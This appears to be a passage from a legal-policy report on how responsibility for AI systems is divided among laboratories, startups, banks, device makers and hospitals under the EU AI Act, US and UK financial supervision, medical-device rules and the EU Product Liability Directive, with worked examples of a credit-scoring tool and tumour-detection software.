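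Under Article 25(3), a manufacturer is the provider of a high-risk AI system if the system is a safety component of a product in Section A of Annex I and goes on the market or into service under the manufacturer's name. A medical device company that buys such a component from a startup therefore takes on the provider's duties. The omnibus moved machinery out of Section A, so machine builders will mostly follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. It also narrowed what counts as a safety component, so functions that only assist users or improve performance do not automatically qualify if their failure would endanger nobody.

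Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose AI system, model, tool, service, component or process goes into it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

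### Four ways for the bank to buy

The bank's role depends on how it obtains the scoring tool.

| The bank... | Provider | What the other company owes | What a contract can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses the tool off the shelf | Startup | All the provider's duties | Who pays and who helps, but not who is the provider |
| puts its own name on the tool | Bank | Help under Article 25(2) | How the parties divide the provider's obligations |
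| commissions the tool and uses it under its own name | Bank | Help under the Article 25(4) agreement | What the startup must deliver, but not who is the provider |
| turns a general tool to credit scoring | Usually the bank | Help under Article 25(2), unless the supplier opted out | Whether the supplier helps anyway |

In the off-the-shelf version, the bank could promise to reimburse the startup for any fine or to run the startup's tests, but the authorities would still expect the startup to produce the documentation and answer for it. The bank also cannot pass its own duties to the startup. It may hire the startup to train its loan officers, but the bank remains responsible for their competence.

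Of the three routes, Article 25 mentions a contract only for rebranding. A bank that rebrands the system becomes the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". It is unclear whether this leaves the startup answerable to the authorities or only lets the bank delegate the work. Article 25(2) favours the second reading, because it ends the original provider's role after a rebranding and makes no exception for contracts. The draft guidelines repeat the proviso without explaining it. A cautious bank would have the startup do the conformity assessment but would keep the evidence itself. Under either reading, other law such as the Product Liability Directive, rather than the contract, determines what the bank or the startup owes an injured applicant.

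If the bank commissions the tool, it can become the provider without Article 25, because the Act's basic definition includes a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A startup that supplies the tool under its own brand would ordinarily remain the provider, even if the bank paid for the development. The two companies can agree on this before launch. In 2022, while the Act was still a draft, Engler and Renda asked for clearer rules on who the provider is in several common business models, and some of that uncertainty remains.

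In the general-tool version, the bank licenses a chat assistant and writes instructions that make it rank loan applicants, with no scoring startup involved. The bank becomes the provider because it has given the assistant a new purpose, even if the technology is unchanged. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion for a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system.

Under the draft classification guidelines, the assistant would already count as high-risk if its supplier advertised it as suitable for any business task and did not exclude credit scoring. The change-of-purpose rule covers only systems that are not already high-risk, so the supplier might be the provider and the bank only a deployer. Suppliers have good reason to avoid this by excluding high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. Doing so also frees them from helping a bank that uses the assistant for credit scoring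 anyway. The bank would then have all the provider's duties and no statutory help under Article 25(2).

The provider is harder to identify if loan officers use the assistant only to summarise account statements and then make the decisions themselves. Schnurr considers a similar case, in which personnel staff use a general assistant to compare candidates, and finds it unclear whether this changes the system's purpose. A low threshold for finding such a change would turn many ordinary users into providers, which Schnurr thinks could conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

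### When fine-tuning makes the startup a model provider

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Because the startup fine-tuned the laboratory's model, it might seem to have become a model provider as well as the provider of the scoring tool.

According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

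The startup is far below this threshold. Suppose its 200,000 loan files contain 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and it trains on them three times, for a total of 3 billion tokens. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so if the laboratory trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the startup used about one five-thousandth of the original computing power. It would need nearly 1,700 times as much to reach a third of the original.

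If the startup doesn't know how much computing power the laboratory used, the guidelines provide fixed limits of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one that poses systemic risk. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By that rule, the startup's fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, about 4% of the lower limit.

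Computing power is easy to measure but predicts risk poorly, since a little training on badly chosen data can do real damage. The startup must test the finished tool as a high-risk system whether or not it is also a model provider, so the one-third rule matters less for safety than it may seem.

The rule still leaves the laboratory responsible for the base model. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build on those models. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations under the Act. This gives the startup some information even if it is too small to bargain for more.

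### Whether information should pass directly or link by link

Documentation about a general-purpose model will seldom cover everything the provider of a credit-scoring tool needs to know. The provider may need to know what gaps the laboratory found in its data, what makes performance deteriorate, or whether another customer has reported a similar incident. A second CERRE paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), considers how providers could get this information through the written agreements under Article 25(4).

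If the startup is the provider and buys from the laboratory, the two make an agreement. Arrangements are harder when the bank is the provider, because it may have a contract only with the startup. Under a direct system, the bank would also need an agreement with the laboratory, and perhaps with data suppliers and a cloud company. Under a link-by-link system, the bank would ask the startup, which would ask the laboratory and pass on the answer.

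Schnurr concedes that the wording of Article 25(4) suggests direct agreements, but recommends the link-by-link system on practical grounds. The bank cannot contract with a supplier it does not know about, and the supplier may not know about the bank either, especially if an AI agent looks something up on an outside web service while it is running. Passing requests through existing contracts needs fewer agreements and adapts more easily when a supplier changes. Schnurr finds some support in Recital 88, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to inputs that the provider itself incorporates into the system.

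The weakness of Schnurr's proposal is that it would impose Article 25(4) duties only on suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. If the bank is the provider and the laboratory deals only with the startup, the laboratory would owe neither of them anything under that paragraph. The startup would have to negotiate with the laboratory for the information the bank needs, and a company of thirty people has little leverage over a large laboratory. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address these upstream exchanges and asks for official guidance.

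A second proposal would let suppliers avoid Article 25(4) by ruling out high-risk use of their products, for example in their terms of service. This opt-out would not apply if the supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had knowingly accepted that use. Schnurr argues that without the opt-out, the high-risk rules would spread to ordinary digital services whose makers never chose that market. But the Act contains an opt-out only in Article 25(2). Legislators revised both paragraphs in 2026 and still gave Article 25(4) only an open-source exemption, so the proposal seems closer to amending the law than interpreting it.

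Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Article 25(5) protects confidential information under Articles 25(2) and 25(3), but does not mention Article 25(4). Schnurr relies instead on Recital 88, which calls for such protection, but a recital cannot create a legal rule by itself. The secrets include source code and the model's internal numbers, and suppliers may also regard performance figures as sensitive. Schnurr suggests publishing harmless facts, sharing more sensitive ones under confidentiality agreements, and letting a trusted third party or a regulator examine the rest. A third party could do this under a contract, but sending information to a regulator instead of the provider would need further guidance. For the scoring tool, an independent tester could examine the laboratory's bias results and tell the startup only whether they reveal a problem for lending.

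Schnurr would also limit a provider's requests to those that relate to a specific obligation under the Act, and would allow a wider range of questions about inputs that have more influence on the system's risks. The startup could then ask the laboratory a great deal, since the base model affects every score. Suppliers would also have to disclose some information without being asked, such as an update that affects risk, because a provider cannot ask about a change it does not know about.

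Large suppliers have an interest in the outcome, because the direct-contract condition and the right to rule out high-risk use would both reduce upstream suppliers' obligations. CERRE's corporate members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and all three gave support or input to the series in which both papers appeared. Their involvement does not discredit Schnurr's arguments, and CERRE states that its members bear no responsibility for the content and that it also discussed drafts with regulators and civil-society groups.

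Academic work on supply chains gives reasons for wanting more than a link-by-link system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for companies' inability to see past their immediate partners, which such a system would not change. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which drew on 15 interviews and a workshop, lists unclear responsibilities, responsibility gaps and the transfer of liability among the problems of the AI value chain. Three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised a related concern in a November 2026 open letter, summarised by Uuk, about the most advanced general-purpose models rather than Article 25. They argued that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The same concern applies to a chain of written answers, in which the bank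 would depend on the startup's account of what the laboratory had told it.

A workable compromise would keep sending routine questions through each supplier in turn, but let the provider go directly to a known upstream supplier if its immediate supplier could not answer. The laboratory would then receive few extra requests, and the bank would not depend entirely on the startup's bargaining power.

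### Tools already on the market and missing guidance

Even after 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to every scoring tool. Cooley explains that a startup that lawfully puts a tool on the market before that date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without the new obligations, provided that the design does not change significantly. A bank that buys in 2028 should therefore ask whether the tool is subject to the high-risk rules. The exemption may not last long for a tool built on a laboratory's model, because if the laboratory retires that model, the startup's move to a new one could well be a significant enough change to trigger the full duties.

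The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, authorities presume that a company complies with a requirement if it follows the official European standards for it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, one such standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

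Official advice on the supply chain is also incomplete. The Commission published draft classification guidelines in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Its AI Office is allowed, but not required, to recommend voluntary model terms for the written agreements.

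None of these three documents appears to have come out by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a summary of a meeting with member states on 18 November, does not mention them. For now, a startup negotiating with a laboratory has no official template to propose and no official answer to a claim by the laboratory that it can rule out high-risk use.

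## What financial and health regulators expect of firms that buy models

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, but the bank in the example already answers to a financial supervisor. Supervisors let a bank buy almost any tool as long as the bank manages the risks, and they usually leave the bank to get what it needs from the vendor. Health regulators treat device manufacturers in much the same way and ask far less of hospitals.

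### American guidance on model risk

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. It covers *model risk*, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another banking regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017.

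Under SR 11-7, regulators applied the same principles to purchased models as to models banks built themselves. According to *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new guidance by the consultancy Management Solutions, the regulators recognised that a bank might not see a vendor's code, but still expected it to validate its own use of the product. They also told banks to require test results from the vendor and to plan for what they would do if the vendor stopped supporting the model. An American bank buying the scoring tool would have asked the startup how the tool performed at the three earlier lenders, then compared the tool's scores with the repayment records of the bank's own customers.

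On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The last section of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* deals with vendor products. It accepts that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but keeps the principles of model risk management in force for whatever the bank buys. Under that section, sound practice for a bank includes:

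- validating the product, with its own staff or outside experts;
- understanding the model's design, development data and performance;
- monitoring the model and comparing its output with real outcomes, to see whether it stays accurate and fit for purpose;
- documenting, justifying and evaluating any changes that adapt the model to the bank's needs.

Comparing scores with outcomes could expose the seasonal-income fault. This works best before launch, on old loans that the bank granted without the tool. After launch, the bank sees repayments only from people it accepted, so it cannot tell directly from its records whether the fishermen it refused would have repaid.

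The new section no longer tells banks to require test results from vendors or to prepare for losing a vendor's support. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". A bank can still ask for test results, but it can no longer argue in negotiations that its regulators expect it to insist on them.

The agencies also relaxed the timing of validation. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may use the model before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

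### Who falls outside the new guidance

A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance, but the agencies say in a footnote that they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC and FDIC have since defined that phrase in a final rule issued on 27 August 2026, which PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes as setting a higher bar for supervisors to act.

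The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. An American counterpart of the example bank might have only $8 billion, although the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which was the older document closest to the bank's situation.

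The guidance's most important exclusion is generative AI and *agentic* AI (systems that take actions with some independence), which the agencies left out because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank must choose suitable controls for these systems through its ordinary risk management. It is unclear whether the exclusion applies to the scoring tool, which uses a generative language model but mainly produces a number, because the guidance does not define generative AI. The guidance would plainly cover the tool if the startup had built the score with conventional statistics. The exclusion may therefore leave banks with the least guidance on the tools that are hardest to inspect.

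Banks had not necessarily wanted this. In an October 2025 comment letter to the White House's science office, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, said the old guidance needed clarifying but still gave banks an effective foundation for managing model risk as they adopted AI (CBA, 2025).

The agencies promised to follow up with a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have issued it. On 9 July, CRA (2026), a consultancy, still described it as planned. The OCC published a request in November 2025, but it concerned small banks' dealings with their main technology suppliers.

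The OCC's framework for its examiners, dated 4 November 2026, lists credit decisions among the uses they may review and vendor risk among sixteen areas to consider (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what regulators previously called artificial intelligence. It suggests classifying a tool by the consequences of failure instead of its technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. By that measure, a tool that helps decide who gets a loan deserves close attention.

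According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework sets no expectations or requirements for banks. But it suggests that some model risk principles can guide the use of generative tools, with adjustments for models that a third party runs or keeps updating. An OCC examiner could therefore ask how the bank tested the scoring tool, but could not cite the framework as a rule the bank had broken.

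Other examiners are asking similar questions. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September.

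### What still covers a generative tool in America

A bank that buys a generative tool still has to manage its relationship with the vendor. The main guidance is a joint document on third-party relationships that the three federal banking agencies issued in June 2023 to replace their separate ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators issue joint guidance on third-party risk management* (2023). It covers technology suppliers whether or not their products contain a model. It applies from planning and *due diligence* (the checks a buyer makes before signing) through contract negotiation and monitoring to termination.

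A startup has no duty to answer a bank's questions. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank that cannot get the information it wants should record what is missing and consider how to reduce the risk, for example by using other information or adding its own controls. If the remaining risk is too high, it should look for another vendor.

On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a shorter replacement for this guidance. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 text remains in effect.

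The banking agencies' proposed update to their 2023 guidance on third-party risk would make it easier for banks to work with startups. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the agencies think banks have read the 2023 text as discouraging deals with new and innovative companies. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that a vendor's other strengths make up for its short history, its refusal of site visits or its inability to share certain information. Examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The agencies would drop the detailed lists of points to consider when negotiating and monitoring contracts. Like the 2023 guidance, the new text would not be binding, and the bank would remain liable for what its vendors do when they carry out regulated banking activities.

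Whether that flexibility is wise depends on what the vendor withholds. If a startup has only two years of accounts, the bank can compensate by keeping a second supplier ready. But if the startup won't describe the borrowers in its training data, the bank can learn little about fishing families from other lenders' good references and would have to run its own test.

Lenders are also bound by Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, unlike the guidance, requires them to tell a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or how to request them. The bank cannot simply copy the reasons that the scoring tool writes, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match what lowered the score. The bank may need the startup's help to check whether the explanation is accurate.

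Regulation B also requires local validation in some cases. In general, a lender may let a scoring system count an applicant's age only if the system is statistically sound, and even then it may not count old age against the applicant. If the lender obtained the system from someone else and could not at first validate it on its own credit experience, it must do so once it has enough experience. If the system fails, it no longer qualifies as statistically sound for that lender. This rule is unusually close to what the example calls for, but it matters only if the tool uses age.

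Small American banks may struggle to use any of these rules. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports the regulators' view that the companies running banks' central systems sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. OCC (2025) warned in its November 2025 request that consolidation among essential suppliers, including AI suppliers, can reduce community banks' negotiating power. Federal agencies can examine some bank service companies directly, but they are unlikely to prioritize a small startup.

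One proposed remedy is to check each vendor once for many banks. Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, described early talks between the FDIC and trade groups about a body that would certify technology companies that pass voluntary checks. Banks could use the certificate in their own vendor reviews, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Such a body could test the startup's security and finances, and perhaps the quality of its documentation, for all of them. It could not establish that the tool works for one bank's seasonal earners unless it tested the tool on that bank's data.

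A binding rule from Colorado's insurance regulator requires life, car and health insurers that use outside consumer data and algorithms to maintain a governance system that guards against unfair discrimination, including a process for choosing and overseeing vendors. The insurer stays responsible when a vendor supplies the model. Elsewhere, many states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body. It encourages insurers to seek audit rights and a promise that the vendor will cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

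### Contract rights in the European Union and supervision in Britain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, aims to keep financial firms running when their technology fails or is attacked. It covers digital services that firms buy on a continuing basis, so it would cover the scoring tool if the startup hosts it. As in America, the bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, but DORA also specifies much of what the contract must contain.

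Every contract for such a service must describe the service, state where the vendor will process data, guarantee access to the data if the vendor fails, and set out termination rights. The vendor must promise to help when an incident affects the service and to cooperate with the bank's supervisors. DORA demands more if the service supports a *critical or important function*, one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. For a regional lender, assessing loan applications could well qualify. The contract must then also include:

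- precise performance targets;
- a duty on the vendor to report developments that could materially affect the service;
- rights for the bank and its supervisor to enter, inspect and audit;
- an exit plan with a transition period, during which the vendor keeps the service going while the bank moves elsewhere.

These terms give the bank more leverage than American guidance does. If the startup refuses an audit clause, the bank cannot legally sign the contract, so the startup loses the sale. A supplementary regulation of 2025 also requires contracts for critical functions to secure equivalent access and audit rights over important subcontractors, which might include the laboratory if the startup runs the tool on the laboratory's servers. If the laboratory refuses inspections by a regional bank, the startup might have to host the model itself, if the laboratory allows that, or give up this kind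 of customer.

DORA deals mainly with the security and availability of a service. A tool could meet every security standard, run without interruption, and still mark down fishing families. The bank could add accuracy for different groups of borrowers to the performance targets, but DORA does not require it to.

Other EU guidance comes closer to addressing that problem. In 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision, issued guidelines on granting loans. Under these guidelines, banks that use automated models to judge creditworthiness should understand the models' assumptions and limitations and make sure the models are traceable and robust. A bank could use DORA's audit rights to get the information it needs to follow the guidelines.

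British supervisors come closer to asking outright for local validation. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied model risk principles since May 2024. A bank using a vendor's model should satisfy itself that someone has validated the model to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate its own use of the model. It should then monitor performance using its own outcomes. Unlike their American counterpart, the principles do not exclude generative AI. But they apply only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital needs, and many smaller lenders don't have that permission.

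The same authority expects banks to secure access, audit and information rights in important outsourcing contracts. If a supplier refuses terms that a bank needs in order to comply, the bank should tell the authority. The authority can then notice when a supplier is refusing the same terms to several banks, which no single bank could discover alone.

The Financial Stability Board cannot impose rules on banks, but it influences the national authorities that can. Its 2023 toolkit on third-party risk advised firms to focus on suppliers that support critical services, including those further up the chain whose failure would interrupt such a service. Under this advice, the bank using the scoring tool would pay some attention to the laboratory, but mainly because the laboratory might fail and less because it might introduce bias.

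### Medical devices and hospital software

Suppose a medical device company buys a startup's image-recognition model and builds it into a product that looks for tumours on lung X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds the device company responsible for the finished product. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers that sets detailed requirements for purchasing.

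The company must choose suppliers by their ability to meet its requirements, with scrutiny proportionate to the device's risk, and must keep monitoring them. It must specify what the purchased component has to do and verify that it does so. Where applicable, a written agreement must require the supplier to give notice before making changes that could affect whether the component meets the purchase requirements. When the company learns of a change, it must determine whether the change affects the device. These rules guard against unannounced upstream updates that could disrupt the scoring tool.

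The FDA's quality rules do not apply to a startup that makes only a component. If the startup will not explain how it trained the model, the device company may try to compensate with more testing of its own. If the company still cannot show that the component is suitable, it should not use the model. Selling a device made in breach of the quality rules is unlawful, so the company has a stronger reason to reject the model than an American bank following voluntary guidance. The startup would have these duties itself if it sold the finished X-ray software under its own name.

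Some clinical software is not a medical device under American law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, if the programs do not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that reads a patient's record, suggests checking a drug dose and gives the reasons might be excluded. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 lets more of these products avoid its review.

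No federal regulator checks whether such products work before they are sold, and no general federal rule requires hospitals to test them on their own patients. Since May 2025, an anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital could comply without measuring how accurate a tool is. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published voluntary advice that encourages them to ask vendors for evidence of testing and to monitor tools locally.

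A federal disclosure rule, HTI-1, was meant to help hospitals judge predictive tools. The health department's office for health technology issued the rule, which has applied since January 2025 to developers of certified electronic health records. Federal payment programmes push hospitals to use these certified systems. Developers must let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with their records system, including its purpose, the data behind it, the uses to avoid, how the developer checked fairness, and how the tool performed in outside tests.

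The rule requires developers to disclose tests but not to run them. A developer may mark some facts, including results from outside validation, as unavailable. A hospital can still use a blank entry to see which test it may have to run itself. The rule also doesn't cover tools that a hospital buys directly from a startup rather than through the records developer.

In December 2025 the same office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. A hospital buying a predictive tool would be unwise to rely on them, but it can ask the vendor for the same information before signing.

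### When the vendor refuses

The table sets the regimes side by side. "Should" marks guidance and "must" marks a binding rule.

| Regime | Who tests | What the buyer can ask of the vendor | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (2026) | Bank should validate; generative AI excluded | Information about design, data and performance | Bank relies on its own tests and monitoring |
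| US third-party guidance (2023) | Bank should assess the vendor and monitor it | Whatever it can negotiate | Bank should reduce the risk, accept it or go elsewhere |
| DORA | Bank must manage technology risk; no specific test of model accuracy | Terms set by law, including audit and exit rights for critical functions | Bank must not sign |
| UK model risk and outsourcing rules | Bank should validate its own use, if the model principles apply to it | Evidence of validation; audit and information rights in important contracts | Bank should tell the supervisor |
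| US device rules | Device maker must verify the component | Proof that it meets requirements; notice of changes where applicable | Device maker must verify by other means or not use it |
| US clinical software outside device rules | No general duty; hospital decides | HTI-1 facts, if the records developer supplies the tool | Hospital tests the tool, accepts the risk or goes elsewhere |

In all six regimes, the usual penalty for a vendor that will not cooperate is losing the customer, which is a much more serious threat to a startup with a handful of clients than to a laboratory with thousands. DORA makes the threat more credible because every bank in the EU must ask for the same basic terms, so a vendor that refuses one bank risks losing them all. American guidance lets each bank decide how much missing information it can tolerate, so a vendor that turns down a cautious bank can sell to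 a less cautious one.

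## Who is liable to the injured person, and who can recover from whom

Supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, and health regulators can stop a device company from selling a product, but neither usually gets money for the person harmed, who needs a legal claim against someone. The newest European law on such claims is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Products from before that date remain under a 1985 directive, but a substantial modification or update after it may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

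Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after release.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product. According to its preamble, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and a provider under the AI Act should count as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

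### Who must pay when a device misses a tumour

Suppose a device company builds lung X-ray software around a startup's model, as in the earlier example, and the software misses a hospital patient's tumour. The patient starts treatment a year late, and a court values the resulting injury at €300,000. Under Article 8, the patient can claim from the device company, which is liable for defects in any component it chose to build in. The patient can also claim from the startup if its model was defective and made the whole product defective.

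The laboratory that made the general-purpose model underlying the startup's product might be liable on the same basis. But a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The laboratory would probably argue that its model worked as described and that the startup's fine-tuning made it unsafe for reading X-rays. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

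Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so the patient can collect the full €300,000 from whichever is easiest to sue. Neither a contract between the companies nor a mistake by someone else can reduce that sum. Even if the hospital's radiologist should have spotted the tumour, the device company still owes the patient the full amount.

The hospital is usually outside the directive because it only uses the product. It may be liable under national medical negligence rules, which the directive leaves in place. It would become a manufacturer if it put its own name on the software, or if it substantially modified the software without the device company's consent and then put it into service.

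### Proving a defect inside a model

A patient can hardly know why a model missed a tumour, but Article 9 of the directive lets a patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. According to the preamble, the defendant may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. The directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so a patient who suspects that the startup's training data was at fault has a reason to sue the startup as well.

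Article 10 also lets the patient win without fully proving the defect. A court must presume one if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble names machine learning as a source of such complexity and adds that the patient need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

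The presumption about disclosure does not cover a startup's failure to test its model on, say, older patients, because the startup then has no results to withhold. The presumption about safety rules may cover it once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, since a provider that skipped a required test would have broken one of those duties. The preamble gives a similar example, a product that lacks the logging the law requires.

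Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the defect came from software or updates within their control, however, they cannot avoid liability by showing that it appeared after the sale. A device company that lets the startup replace its model every few months therefore remains liable for defects in each new version.

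### Late and uneven national laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national law, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no visible progress. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were aiming to finish in the autumn. The Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late.

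The delay matters because a patient generally cannot sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone. In a country that has not yet passed a new law, the courts would apply the old law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Countries may deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have known of the defect, and Finland will continue to do so. Finland and Sweden drafted an easier test for "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

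### The waiver for small software vendors

A device company that has paid the patient can seek recourse from the startup under national law. If a court held the startup 80% responsible, for example, it might owe the device company €240,000. Article 12(2) removes this right of recourse if three conditions hold:

- the device company built the startup's software into its own product;
- the startup was a micro or small enterprise when it placed that software on the market;
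- the device company agreed by contract to waive the right.

The directive takes its size limits from a 2003 European Commission recommendation. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet total of at most €10 million. For a microenterprise, the limits are fewer than 10 staff and €2 million. A startup with 30 employees and €4 million in sales qualifies as small.

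A startup's investors can affect whether it counts as small. A company that owns at least 25% of the startup normally counts as its partner, and the startup must add a proportionate share of the partner's staff to its own. If a device company with 1,000 employees bought 30% of the startup, the startup would have to add 300 employees to its count and would no longer be small. Venture capital funds are generally exempt from this rule unless they control the startup.

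The test depends on the startup's size when it releases the component, so the startup keeps the protection for that component even if it grows later. It is less clear whether a heavily revised model counts as a new component, in which case the startup's size would have to be assessed again. The directive does not give larger vendors and laboratories this protection, so national law determines whether a similar promise to them is valid.

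The patient can still demand the full €300,000 from the startup despite the waiver, which only prevents the device company from making the startup reimburse damages the company has paid. The startup would need an indemnity to make the device company cover damages the startup itself has to pay.

The preamble justifies the waiver as support for innovation by small software companies, and points out that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable in any case. But the waiver also gives the startup less reason to test. Suppose a fault in the model would cause €2 million of harm to patients, which the startup could afford to pay. A test costs €40,000 and cuts the chance of the fault from 4% to 1%, which reduces expected harm by €60,000. The table shows who gains from the test if all the patients claim from the device company.

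| Recourse | What the test saves the startup | What the test saves the device company |
|---|---|---|
| Device company recovers everything | €60,000 | €0 |
| Device company recovers half | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Device company has waived recourse | €0 | €60,000 |

With full recourse, the startup should run the test, and the device company's only financial reason to check its work is the risk that the startup cannot pay. If they share the loss equally, neither would pay for the test alone. Under the waiver, the device company should pay for the test and check that the startup ran it. The startup still has some reason to want the test, because patients might sue it directly. But if it expected to face only a quarter of the claims, the test would save it just €15,000.

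The waiver does the least damage when the device company can find the fault itself, for instance by running the model on scans from its own customers. It does more damage when the fault lies in training data that only the startup can see. In that case, the device company could make the waiver conditional on the startup running agreed tests. Article 12(2) does not appear to prevent this. For very large losses, the waiver makes less difference than it seems to, because the startup could not have paid anyway (the judgment-proof problem described earlier).

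### What is left for the refused applicant

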